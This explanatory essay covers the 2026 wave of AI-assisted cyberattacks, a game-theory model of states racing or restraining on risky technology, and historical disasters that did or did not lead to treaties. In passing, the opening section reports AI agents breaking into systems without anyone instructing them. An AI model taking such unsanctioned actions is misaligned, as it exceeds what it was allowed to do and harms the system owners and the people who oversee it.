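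On 5 December, the FBI issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), whose title follows a Trump administration order to call AI "super intelligence". The warning dates the campaigns to October or earlier and lists signs of an Artex attack, such as the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website to identify itself. This sign identifies the tool but not the person using it, and both criminals and state-backed groups use Artex. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026).

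Defenders also use AI, and sometimes find flaws before attackers do. On 21 October the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found them with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches*. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem*. Five days later, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation. The episode looks like a near miss that people handled by installing updates.

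Japan has unusually good figures, because companies there must report a breach of personal data within three to five days of discovering it. The regulator received 303 reports of unauthorised access in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate rose about fivefold. The number of separate attacks may have risen less, since one break-in at a cloud provider can affect many of its customers. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, according to *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, but the reports don't show how many.

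Japan's politicians reacted quickly. By 12 October the ruling party was speaking of "a state of emergency in cyber space", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Japan steps up warnings as cyberattacks expose millions of records*. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered an emergency package on 26 October, and ministers approved it eleven days later. The 10 billion yen ($63 million) package includes a rescue team for companies under attack and a group of experts who will use AI to find weaknesses, according to ABC News' *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks* (2026).

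The government also promised to make more use of "active cyber defence", in which officials enter the servers that hackers are using. Parliament had passed a law on this in May 2025, well before the surge, and the power became available in October. Takaichi has now asked a minister to consider revising that law. Her government is also speeding up talks on blocking websites that display stolen data, and it admitted that basic security had been inadequate in many of the breaches (*Japan Adopts Emergency Cybersecurity Package amid Data Breaches* (2026)). The measures announced so far mostly help companies and give the state powers, and they would give customers whose data leaked few new ways to hold a company to account.

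The United States had done less by early December. On 9 November, CISA introduced a more detailed form for reporting incidents, but it remained voluntary for most companies. In September, after attacks on water systems, members of the House proposed a $100 million trial to give operators of essential services free access to the most advanced AI models (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Industry groups asked Congress to extend a 2015 law on sharing threat information by ten years (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). Two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, urged the White House to launch a national defensive effort (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*).

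Most of these American proposals would help organisations defend themselves, but would put no new duties on the companies that develop AI. Some House Democrats demanded such duties at a hearing on 2 December, but mainly in response to AI agents that had broken into systems without anyone telling them to, as Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*.

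## When a disaster leads states to an agreement

Governments that had suffered cyber-attacks reached a binding agreement on cybercrime, but not one that limits their own attacks. After a disaster, states can agree that something is dangerous and still be unwilling to give it up. A simple model helps show when this will happen.

### Two states that can race or restrain

Suppose two rival states are developing the same risky technology, and each can either race ahead or hold back. Each state that races gains g and adds q to the chance of a disaster. If a disaster happens, each state loses L, whichever of them caused it. If both hold back, neither gains or loses anything.

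If both race, each expects g − 2qL. If only one races, it expects g − qL and its rival expects −qL. The table uses illustrative numbers, g = 8 and L = 100.

| q | Both restrain | Both race | One races: the racer | One races: its rival | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0 | 2 | 5 | −3 | Neither wants a deal |
| 0.06 | 0 | −4 | 2 | −6 | Both gain from a deal, but each is tempted to break it |
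| 0.10 | 0 | −12 | −2 | −10 | Each restrains without a deal |

Each state gets 0 from a deal in which both restrain and g − 2qL if both race, so both prefer the deal when 2qL is greater than g. Here, that happens when q is above 0.04.

Whatever its rival does, a state that races gains g and adds qL to its own expected loss. It will therefore keep the deal voluntarily only if qL is greater than g, which requires q to be above 0.08. When q is between 0.04 and 0.08, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing although both would do better if neither did. The thresholds differ because a racing state counts the expected damage to itself but not the equal damage to its rival.

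In this model, a disaster matters because it changes what governments believe about q. If both raise their estimate from 0.03 to 0.06, they will want an agreement but will need inspections or penalties to make it last. If both raise it to 0.10, they will stop anyway.

The outcome is different if only one state changes its mind. Suppose state A raises its estimate to 0.10 after a disaster, while state B keeps its estimate at 0.03. A restrains itself. B now expects 5 from racing alone, more than the 2 it expected when both were racing, so it has no reason to accept a deal worth 0. A could still pay B to stop. B would want at least 5, and A would gain 10 by its own estimate, so any payment between those figures would suit both if A could check that B had stopped.

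If A had raised its estimate only to 0.06, it would have kept racing, because with B racing too, A would have expected −4 from racing and −6 from restraint. Outsiders would have seen no change in A's policy, even though its government now regretted the race.

Events can also change the gain, g. If a safer substitute cut it from 8 to 5, a state that put q at 0.06 would hold back without a deal. But a disaster may make a technology more attractive by showing how powerful it is, as Hiroshima did before the failed atomic control plans of 1946.

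### What more detailed models add

The small model leaves out the fear of falling behind. Suppose q is 0.10, and a state that restrains while its rival races loses a further 5. Each state still does best to restrain if its rival does, but if its rival races, restraining is worth −15 and racing −12, so it races too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects of the other. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would be a "trust dilemma" of this kind, which is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma because neither state wants to race if it trusts the other to restrain.

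*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model, in which one state can be ahead of the other and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Depending on the conditions, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. Under some conditions only the leader pauses, because it would probably win anyway, while the other state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A race is most likely when the two are nearly level. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe.

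*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a shared catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm, however large, cancels out when a player decides whether to move first. The two papers differ on whether one state can make itself safer by holding back. Holding back doesn't make a state safer if its rival will go ahead regardless and cause the same disaster.

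*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high. In between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can then open up a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. If so, an agreement that only makes states share information could still help them show restraint.

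### Chernobyl

The best-known agreements to follow a technological disaster were about sharing information. After a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told other countries nothing for more than two days. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout on 28 April, and the Soviet government admitted the accident that evening, after Sweden asked about it.

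Five months after the Chernobyl explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes and monitors the peaceful use of nuclear energy, adopted two treaties. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, which took effect on 27 October 1986, requires a state to report the time, place and nature of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* took effect in February 1987. It gives states a way to ask one another for emergency help, but each can decide whether to provide it.

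The agency was a major reason for this speed. Its governing board ordered the drafting of both texts on 21 May. Experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and had agreed on them by 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). Both superpowers already belonged to the agency, so the Soviet Union could discuss its accident there without having to accept an invitation from its Cold War rivals.

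Much of the wording was also ready. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) had advised neighbouring countries to tell one another "forthwith" about a release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses both phrases and has a similar list of details to report. American and Soviet experts had taken part in the meeting that produced the guidelines. The agency had also published *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984).

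The Soviet Union had therefore helped to write advice that it did not follow in April 1986. A reporter asked Hans Blix, the agency's director general, whether a convention would have made a difference. He replied that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

The conventions required little of their signatories and included no reactor closures or safety standards. Most delegations considered nuclear power essential and hoped that the agreements would restore public confidence in it. The conference did not adopt proposals to cover nuclear weapons, although the five declared nuclear powers promised to disclose any weapons accident likely to affect a neighbour. It also set aside a Dutch request for states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant.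 Western European governments estimated their losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, mainly from contaminated food. The Soviet Union refused to pay, and the conventions gave them no way to compel payment.

It is unclear whether the notification convention would have worked in April 1986. The head of the Soviet delegation said that officials had not realised how large the accident was or that the contamination would leave the country. If so, they would not have thought they had a duty to report it.

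A later episode also showed that a duty to report is hard to enforce when a government denies that anything happened. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals in Russia. Russia denied that there had been an accident there, and no government admitted to being the source. Russia might have argued that the convention did not apply anyway, because the amounts that reached other countries were too small to endanger health.

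Governments took another eight years to adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves. The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 requires members to report on their own plants and answer each other's questions, but it carries no penalties.

### The operators' associations

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not lead to a treaty. It did no measurable harm outside the United States, and Americans could deal with poor operator training and weak regulation themselves. Protesters there targeted the plant's owner and its American regulators.

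The electricity companies did create a lasting body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979, after a presidential commission had criticised the industry's standards. Its teams of specialists spend time inside each plant and judge how well it is run. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, Camacho quotes Ho Nieh, chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describing these reviews as "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but membership is voluntary, and Camacho reports that several nuclear start-ups are reluctant to join.

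After Chernobyl, nuclear operators from around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow on 15 May 1989, and modelled many of its programmes on INPO's (World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*). Lord Marshall, WANO's first chairman, told the opening session, "It is sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us" (the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*). WANO carried out its first peer review in 1992, at Paks in Hungary, and now has more than 125 members running more than 460 reactors.

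The operators acted out of self-interest. An accident at one company's plant could turn the public against all of them, a point WANO (2026) repeated in its statement on the fortieth anniversary of Chernobyl. But WANO is not an agreement among states, and it keeps its plant reviews confidential, so it does little to make operators answerable to citizens.

These associations suggest that researchers should wait before judging an accident's international effects. In 1981 they would have found few from Three Mile Island, but the response to that accident gave operators a model to copy after Chernobyl.

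### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. The accident received the highest international severity rating, as Chernobyl had, but the IAEA's members responded only with a voluntary action plan. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's head, had suggested that it inspect about one in ten of the world's reactors over three years, but the final plan let governments decide whether to invite inspectors.

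Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require existing plants to meet newer standards where reasonably practicable. The United States and others opposed the amendment, and in February 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead. WANO set up its own commission of 14 senior executives from 12 countries, which recommended changes to the association.

The result was probably weaker partly because much of the fallout went into the Pacific, and serious contamination on land was confined to Japan. Another likely reason is that governments had already adopted the easier measures after Chernobyl. The remaining proposals involved compulsory inspections or expensive changes to old reactors, so they would have met more resistance even if the level of alarm had been the same.

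### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required states to restrain themselves. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and further talks but not to any cuts in CFCs.

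British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, under which industrialised countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The UN Environment Programme had organised the negotiations, so a forum and a framework existed before the discovery.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole, while American research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements. The hole is often described as the shock that produced the treaty, but Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that it had not driven the talks. It may have made the public and politicians more receptive, but its clearest influence came afterwards. Once scientists had confirmed that CFCs were responsible, DuPont, the largest producer,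 promised in March 1988 to stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out.

The economics also made restraint unusually attractive. DuPont said in 1986 that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. For the United States, qL was far greater than g. American officials estimated that the protocol's limits would cost the country about $21 billion, and that it would gain more than $1 trillion in the long run even if it acted alone, mostly because fewer people would die of skin cancer.

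Poorer countries had more reason to keep using CFCs, which were cheap. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. In 1990 the members added a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change, much as state A pays state B in the model. China and India joined over the next two years. Governments have since phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals the protocol covers, compared with 1990 levels.

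### SARS, Ebola and COVID-19

The SARS outbreak of 2003 killed nearly 800 people and spread to more than two dozen countries after Chinese officials had concealed early cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) had been revising its International Health Regulations since 1995, without much urgency. Its members adopted the new version in 2005. A government must now notify WHO within 24 hours of deciding that an outbreak may be an international emergency. SARS helped to produce an agreement that binds every member that does not opt out, although the agreement was not a new treaty.

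The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in 2014 killed more than 11,000 people. WHO declared an international emergency in August, more than four months after Guinea reported the outbreak. WHO's member states then created an emergencies programme and a fund for rapid responses, but took on no major new legal duties.

COVID-19 led to a more ambitious attempt. In December 2021 WHO's members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement, and they adopted it on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved the text the day before by 124 votes to 0, with 11 abstentions (PAHO's *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement*, 2025). Russia, Italy, Poland and Iran were among those abstaining (IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement*). The United States had already withdrawn from the negotiations and has since left WHO.

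Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them, and they have missed their original deadline for it (WHO, 2026). The Chernobyl notification convention needed only three states to take effect, but the Pandemic Agreement will need 60 ratifications, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

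Suppose a laboratory in Kenya identifies a new virus and publishes its genetic sequence, and a company in Europe uses the sequence to design a vaccine. Kenya would want a guaranteed share of the doses. The company would prefer to use the sequence without obligation, and European governments would want their own citizens to get the vaccine quickly. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 over a similar grievance, and the WHO's members did not agree on rules for influenza until 2011.

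African governments have proposed a "federated model" in which countries or regions keep samples and data, and manufacturers must sign a contract to share benefits before getting access (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). The European Union has proposed a rival plan. Both would use binding contracts, but they differ over who should hold the material and when the duty to share should begin (Buder, 2026, *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*). On 22 May 2026, governments extended the talks by a year.

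They have used that time cautiously. At talks in September, some delegations said that, given the stakes, there was "no reason for Parties to rush" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another two weeks of talks in November, the Brazilian co-chair spoke of considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Governments still hope to have the annex ready for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). That would be more than seven years after WHO declared COVID-19 an international emergency.

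### Five conditions

These cases suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a disaster: an institution that can bring states together already exists, the cause of the harm is clear, the harm crosses borders, the main governments' interests are aligned, and a solution is ready. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Event | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned interests | Ready solution | Result |
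|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | No treaty; INPO |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on notification | Yes | Two conventions in five months |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not at first | Yes | Mostly | Nearly | Binding cuts |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding health rules |
| Ebola | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | New programme and fund |
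| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Slight | No | Partly | Voluntary plan |
| COVID-19 | Yes | Origin disputed | Yes | No | Partly | Agreement not yet in force |

**Existing institution.** An institution already existed in all seven cases, so this condition cannot explain why their results differed. States can also reach an agreement without one. No international shipping agency existed when the Titanic sank in April 1912, but Britain invited other governments to a conference in London, and they signed a convention on safety at sea in January 1914. The First World War prevented it from taking full effect. The agreement took 21 months, compared with five after Chernobyl, so an existing institution may mainly save time.

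The ozone negotiations suggest that governments can act on a plausible cause if the remedy is affordable. Negotiators agreed on cuts before scientists had explained the ozone hole, but they already had a well-developed theory of how CFCs destroy ozone. The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 soured relations between the United States and China, but it isn't why governments disagree over the annex to the pandemic agreement.

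**Cross-border harm.** The evidence for this condition is stronger. Three Mile Island caused no significant harm abroad, and most of Fukushima's harm was in Japan. In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in India, far more than Chernobyl killed at first, but governments did not rush to negotiate a treaty. Cross-border harm is clearly not enough, however, because COVID-19 harmed every country and its treaty is still unfinished.

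**Aligned interests** are probably an important condition, but the reasoning can easily become circular, because anyone can look at a treaty and conclude that the governments' interests must have been aligned. A fair test has to use evidence from before the agreement, such as DuPont's 1986 statement about substitutes.

**Ready solution.** The nuclear guidelines, the ozone framework and the revision of the health regulations all predated the events that made them urgent. But officials tend to prepare proposals they think governments will accept, so a ready draft may partly be a sign that agreement would have been easy anyway. Someone who drafted a treaty banning large AI training runs could not expect the same result just because the text was finished.

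Seven cases are too few to separate these explanations. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, so at least 25 combinations are missing. The events are also not independent, since three involved nuclear power, three involved WHO, and later responses built on earlier ones. They are all famous, so they share the bias of other remembered disasters. The cases are enough to show that a severe disaster does not guarantee a treaty, but not to estimate how much any one condition raises the odds.

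The five conditions also leave out how much an agreement requires states to give up. The rules that followed Chernobyl and SARS mainly required governments to share information. Governments have resisted or delayed proposals for inspections and costly repairs after Fukushima, and for sharing vaccines after COVID-19. A duty to warn other countries about an escaped AI agent would be closest to the Chernobyl notification convention. A limit on developing more powerful AI would be closer to the Montreal Protocol, but there would be no substitute like DuPont's, because the capability that makes a model dangerous may also be what governments want from it.

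## World reform, rivalry and emergency powers after great shocks

The treaties that followed Chernobyl and the ozone hole added rules to an international system that otherwise stayed the same. Some people expect a greater shock to change the system itself. G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist at Princeton, developed a theory of how such a shock could persuade powerful governments to limit their own power. The German sociologist Ulrich Beck developed a theory of how it could make people everywhere feel part of one threatened public.

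### Ikenberry on order after major wars

A country that wins a major war can dictate terms for a while, but coercion drains its resources and its advantage will not last. Weaker countries fear that it will dominate or abandon them. In *After victory*, Ikenberry compares the settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945 and argues that both sides can gain from a bargain. The winner ties itself to institutions that give the others a say, and in return they accept its leadership. He thinks democracies can make this bargain more credibly because foreign governments can watch them reach decisions and lobby them. As governments and companies come to rely on the institutions, leaving becomes harder.

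The main objection is that a country strong enough to write the rules is usually strong enough to break them. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted its idea of "binding institutions". Fear of the Soviet Union may explain just as well why the United States treated its allies with restraint after 1945. Ikenberry's defenders can reply that NATO outlived the Soviet Union. But Roland (2003) thought him optimistic about the American formula, and later events have supported the sceptics. From 2017 the United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeals body, and the other members could not stop it. After December 2019 the body could no longer hear cases.

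In Ikenberry's theory, a war can lead to world reform because it destroys the old order and leaves one country with unusual power to build a new one. An industrial accident does neither, so the theory gives little reason to expect one to lead to such reform, however shocking it is.

### Beck on shared catastrophe

Beck (2015), in *Emancipatory catastrophism*, argues that the prospect of a catastrophe could change people's sense of who belongs to their community. He describes three steps. First, people foresee a global disaster that violates norms they hold sacred. This causes an "anthropological shock", which permanently marks their memories. Then, in a "social catharsis", they connect problems they had thought were separate and begin to see distant strangers as fellow victims.

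Beck's main example is Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Before Katrina, American researchers and activists had evidence that some groups were more exposed to flooding, but they had not treated it as a matter of environmental justice. Afterwards they linked flooding to racial inequality, and researchers in other countries took up similar ideas. Beck thought this change required activists to explain who the victims were, who was responsible and what people elsewhere should do.

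Beck's theory is hard to test because he treats a widespread belief that institutions must change as a real transformation, "even if it fails at conferences and in politics". But academics can write differently about floods without anyone gaining more control over flood defences. In *Cosmopolitanizing Catastrophism*, Beck's colleague Levy (2016) suggested replacing the word "emancipatory" with "cosmopolitan", a more modest term.

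Beck's list of possible reactions also omits blaming an enemy. In *Living and coping with world risk society*, he wrote that when risk seems to be everywhere, people can respond only with denial, apathy or transformation. Beck knew that some catastrophes are deliberate, and in *Living in the world risk society* (2006) he separated terrorism from dangers that arise as side effects, but his three reactions don't cover retaliation or an arms race.

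### The atomic bomb and the scientists' movement

Conditions after August 1945 strongly favoured both theories. The worst war in history had just ended, the United States was far stronger than any other country, and the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had killed well over 100,000 people by the end of the year. But governments had already signed the United Nations (UN) Charter six weeks before Hiroshima, and it gave five great powers a Security Council veto each.

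A few scientists sought international control of the atomic bomb before it was used. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and begin talks on controlling it. Churchill thought Bohr was close to committing a crime. After Hiroshima, scientists from the bomb project formed campaign groups, and about thirty of them went to Washington between October and December 1945 to lobby, give interviews and speak in public. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how domestic pressure pushed President Truman to commit the United States to international control before his secretary of state had sought anything in return.

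The campaign for world government began before the atomic bomb. In 1943, former Republican presidential candidate Wendell Willkie sold 1.5 million copies of his book *One World* in four months, according to Common Dreams' *Oppenheimer and World Government*. The bomb gave the idea new urgency. *JFK, One World or None* (Wofford and Daley, 2014) reports that the United World Federalists had 720 chapters and nearly 50,000 members by 1949. Wofford was a leader of the movement, but the congressional record supports his claim that it reached the mainstream. In June 1949, 91 members of the House, including John F. Kennedy and Gerald Ford, sponsored a resolution to develop the UN into a world federation.

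Polls showed support for these ideas, but the answers depended heavily on the question. The 1945 figures come mainly from Zaidi and Dafoe, the 1946 figure from Gallup's *Timeline Of Polling History*, and the 1947 figure from Inkstick's *HG Wells and the War to End War*.

| Year | View | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | The United States should not share the secret of the bomb | About 70 per cent |
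| 1945 | It will not be able to keep the secret | 65 to 90 per cent, depending on the poll |
| 1945 | The UN Security Council should control atomic weapons | 17 per cent |
| 1945 | The major countries should agree never to use them in war | 67 per cent |
| 1946 | The UN should be able to control all armed forces, including America's | 54 per cent |
| 1947 | The UN should become a world government | 56 per cent |

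Americans liked the idea of a world without atomic war more than any particular way of achieving it. Gallup found in March 1946 that 71 per cent of them disapproved of Soviet foreign policy, and few would have wanted Soviet officials to have a vote on American bombs. By June, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, The Spectator (1946) was already writing about the need to keep the subject in the public mind.

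### From the Acheson-Lilienthal report to the Baruch Plan

The American government produced a far more radical proposal for atomic control than most officials would have considered a year earlier. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal led its expert advisers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, drafted most of the advisers' report, which they finished in March 1946.

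Oppenheimer and his colleagues thought inspections would not be enough, because an inspector at a national uranium plant would have to judge whether its owners secretly wanted a bomb. They proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a weapon. Any such plant in other hands would then be a warning in itself. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its territory, its rivals would have some too.

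The plan relied on "denaturing" uranium, or treating it so that governments could use it in power stations but not in bombs, and this turned out to be impossible. The plan also let the United States keep making bombs during the early stages.

Truman asked Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal at the UN. Baruch made several changes:

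- Countries that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could veto it.
- Private companies would keep a role in mining and refining uranium.
- The process would begin with a survey of uranium resources, including the Soviet Union's.

Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its research and of its uranium. Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. Wallace and Acheson also thought the argument over the veto was pointless, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not the Security Council had voted.

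Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946, telling delegates that "the terror created by weapons has never stopped man from employing them" (Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946)). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing Baruch's order, so that countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then work out the controls. This would have required the United States to disarm without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

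Soviet officials had serious objections to the American plan. Inspectors could find the sites that American bombers would need to hit, and the United States and its allies would probably dominate the new authority. But in August 1945 Joseph Stalin had also begun a crash programme to build a bomb, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that in October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

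In late December the UN's atomic commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The first Soviet atomic test followed in August 1949.

### Why the movement failed

The first four steps from event to agreement worked in the United States. The event got attention, people mobilised, and in August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which put the atomic programme under civilian control, as most of the scientists had wanted. But the two governments did not reach an agreement.

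Public mobilisation mattered little at that last step, because American campaigners could not put pressure on Stalin. Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan faced enough separate obstacles to fail even if officials had handled it better. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have seemed to Soviet leaders like a threat to their survival.

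A stronger movement might still have won a more generous American offer. Truman chose Baruch largely to satisfy Congress, and news in February 1946 of Soviet spies in Canada had made cooperation less popular. Meanwhile, the scientists had to fight over the domestic law, and the historian Barton Bernstein found that they gave it far more thought than they gave the plans for international control. The law they helped pass also restricted sharing atomic information with other countries, including Britain.

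Some of the ideas returned in weaker forms. The IAEA, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear material but does not own the world's uranium. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) calls it a less powerful successor to the authority Oppenheimer had imagined. The movement for world government faded as the Cold War set in and never recovered.

### Sputnik and the race that followed

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. It hurt nobody, but a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Americans had known about Soviet missile tests for weeks, but many had paid little attention until they could hear Sputnik on the radio as it passed overhead.

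After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower tried to calm the public. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November, and many scientists, generals and teachers argued for more spending on their own fields. Within a year the government had created NASA and a military research agency, now called DARPA. Congress had also passed the National Defense Education Act, which put about $1 billion into student loans, science teaching and language study. Supporters of federal aid to education had tried for years to get a large bill through Congress, and presenting this one as a defense measure helped them succeed.

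The most dangerous result was a false belief that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States. A secret report to Eisenhower warned of this supposed Soviet lead in November 1957, and Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for missiles that could reach the United States. By then Kennedy had expanded the American missile programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

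After Sputnik, alarm about a technology turned into demand for more of it, because the launch seemed to show that a rival was ahead. The alarm had some basis, since the satellite did reveal something about Soviet rockets, and the reaction paid for a great deal of useful science and education. But both governments learned that being second was humiliating, and politicians who called for restraint risked looking complacent.

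### The rally effect and the Patriot Act

After an attack or crisis, support for leaders in office often rises, which political scientists call the rally effect. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup polls was 51 per cent just before 11 September 2001, 86 per cent a few days after the attacks, and 90 per cent by 22 September. It was still about 80 per cent six months later. Such support can disappear, as it did for his father, whose Gallup rating fell from 89 per cent after the Gulf War of 1991 to 29 per cent the following year.

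John Mueller, who named the rally-round-the-flag effect in 1970, thought that people unite behind a president when their country faces a dramatic international event. Richard Brody and Catherine Shapiro later argued that opposition politicians go quiet in a crisis, so the news contains little criticism and the public concludes that the president is doing well. If they are right, a rally depends partly on whether the opposition keeps criticising the president.

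The opposition said little in autumn 2001. The administration proposed new police and surveillance powers to Congress eight days after the attacks. A House committee unanimously approved a compromise with more safeguards, but Republican leaders replaced it with another text on the morning of the House vote, leaving members little time to read it. The final version of the Patriot Act passed the House by 357 votes to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1, and Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

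Congress had set 16 of the surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the two it left temporary allowed investigators to demand business records, and a secret court accepted the government's view that this covered records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned about this bulk collection only in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked the evidence. Congress ended it in 2015. The expiry date gave legislators a chance to reconsider the provision, but most of them could not judge the phone records programme because they did not know about it or understand it.

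The attacks also led to international cooperation. On 28 September 2001, 17 days later, the Security Council ordered every country to outlaw the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' money. Russia and China voted in favour. Like the later convention on cybercrime, the resolution did little to limit governments. It did not define terrorism, so rulers could apply the word to their opponents.

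### When emergency powers last

Emergency powers allow a government to act without some of the usual checks, for example by issuing decrees or banning gatherings. They can save lives when a legislature cannot meet or would take too long. But a government may also use them for other purposes or keep them after the emergency ends.

In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that democracy was 75 per cent more likely to decline during a state of emergency. If the usual risk were 4 per cent a year, it would rise to 7 per cent, so most democracies would still not decline. Part of the difference may arise because troubled countries have more emergencies, or because leaders who already want more power look for reasons to declare emergencies.

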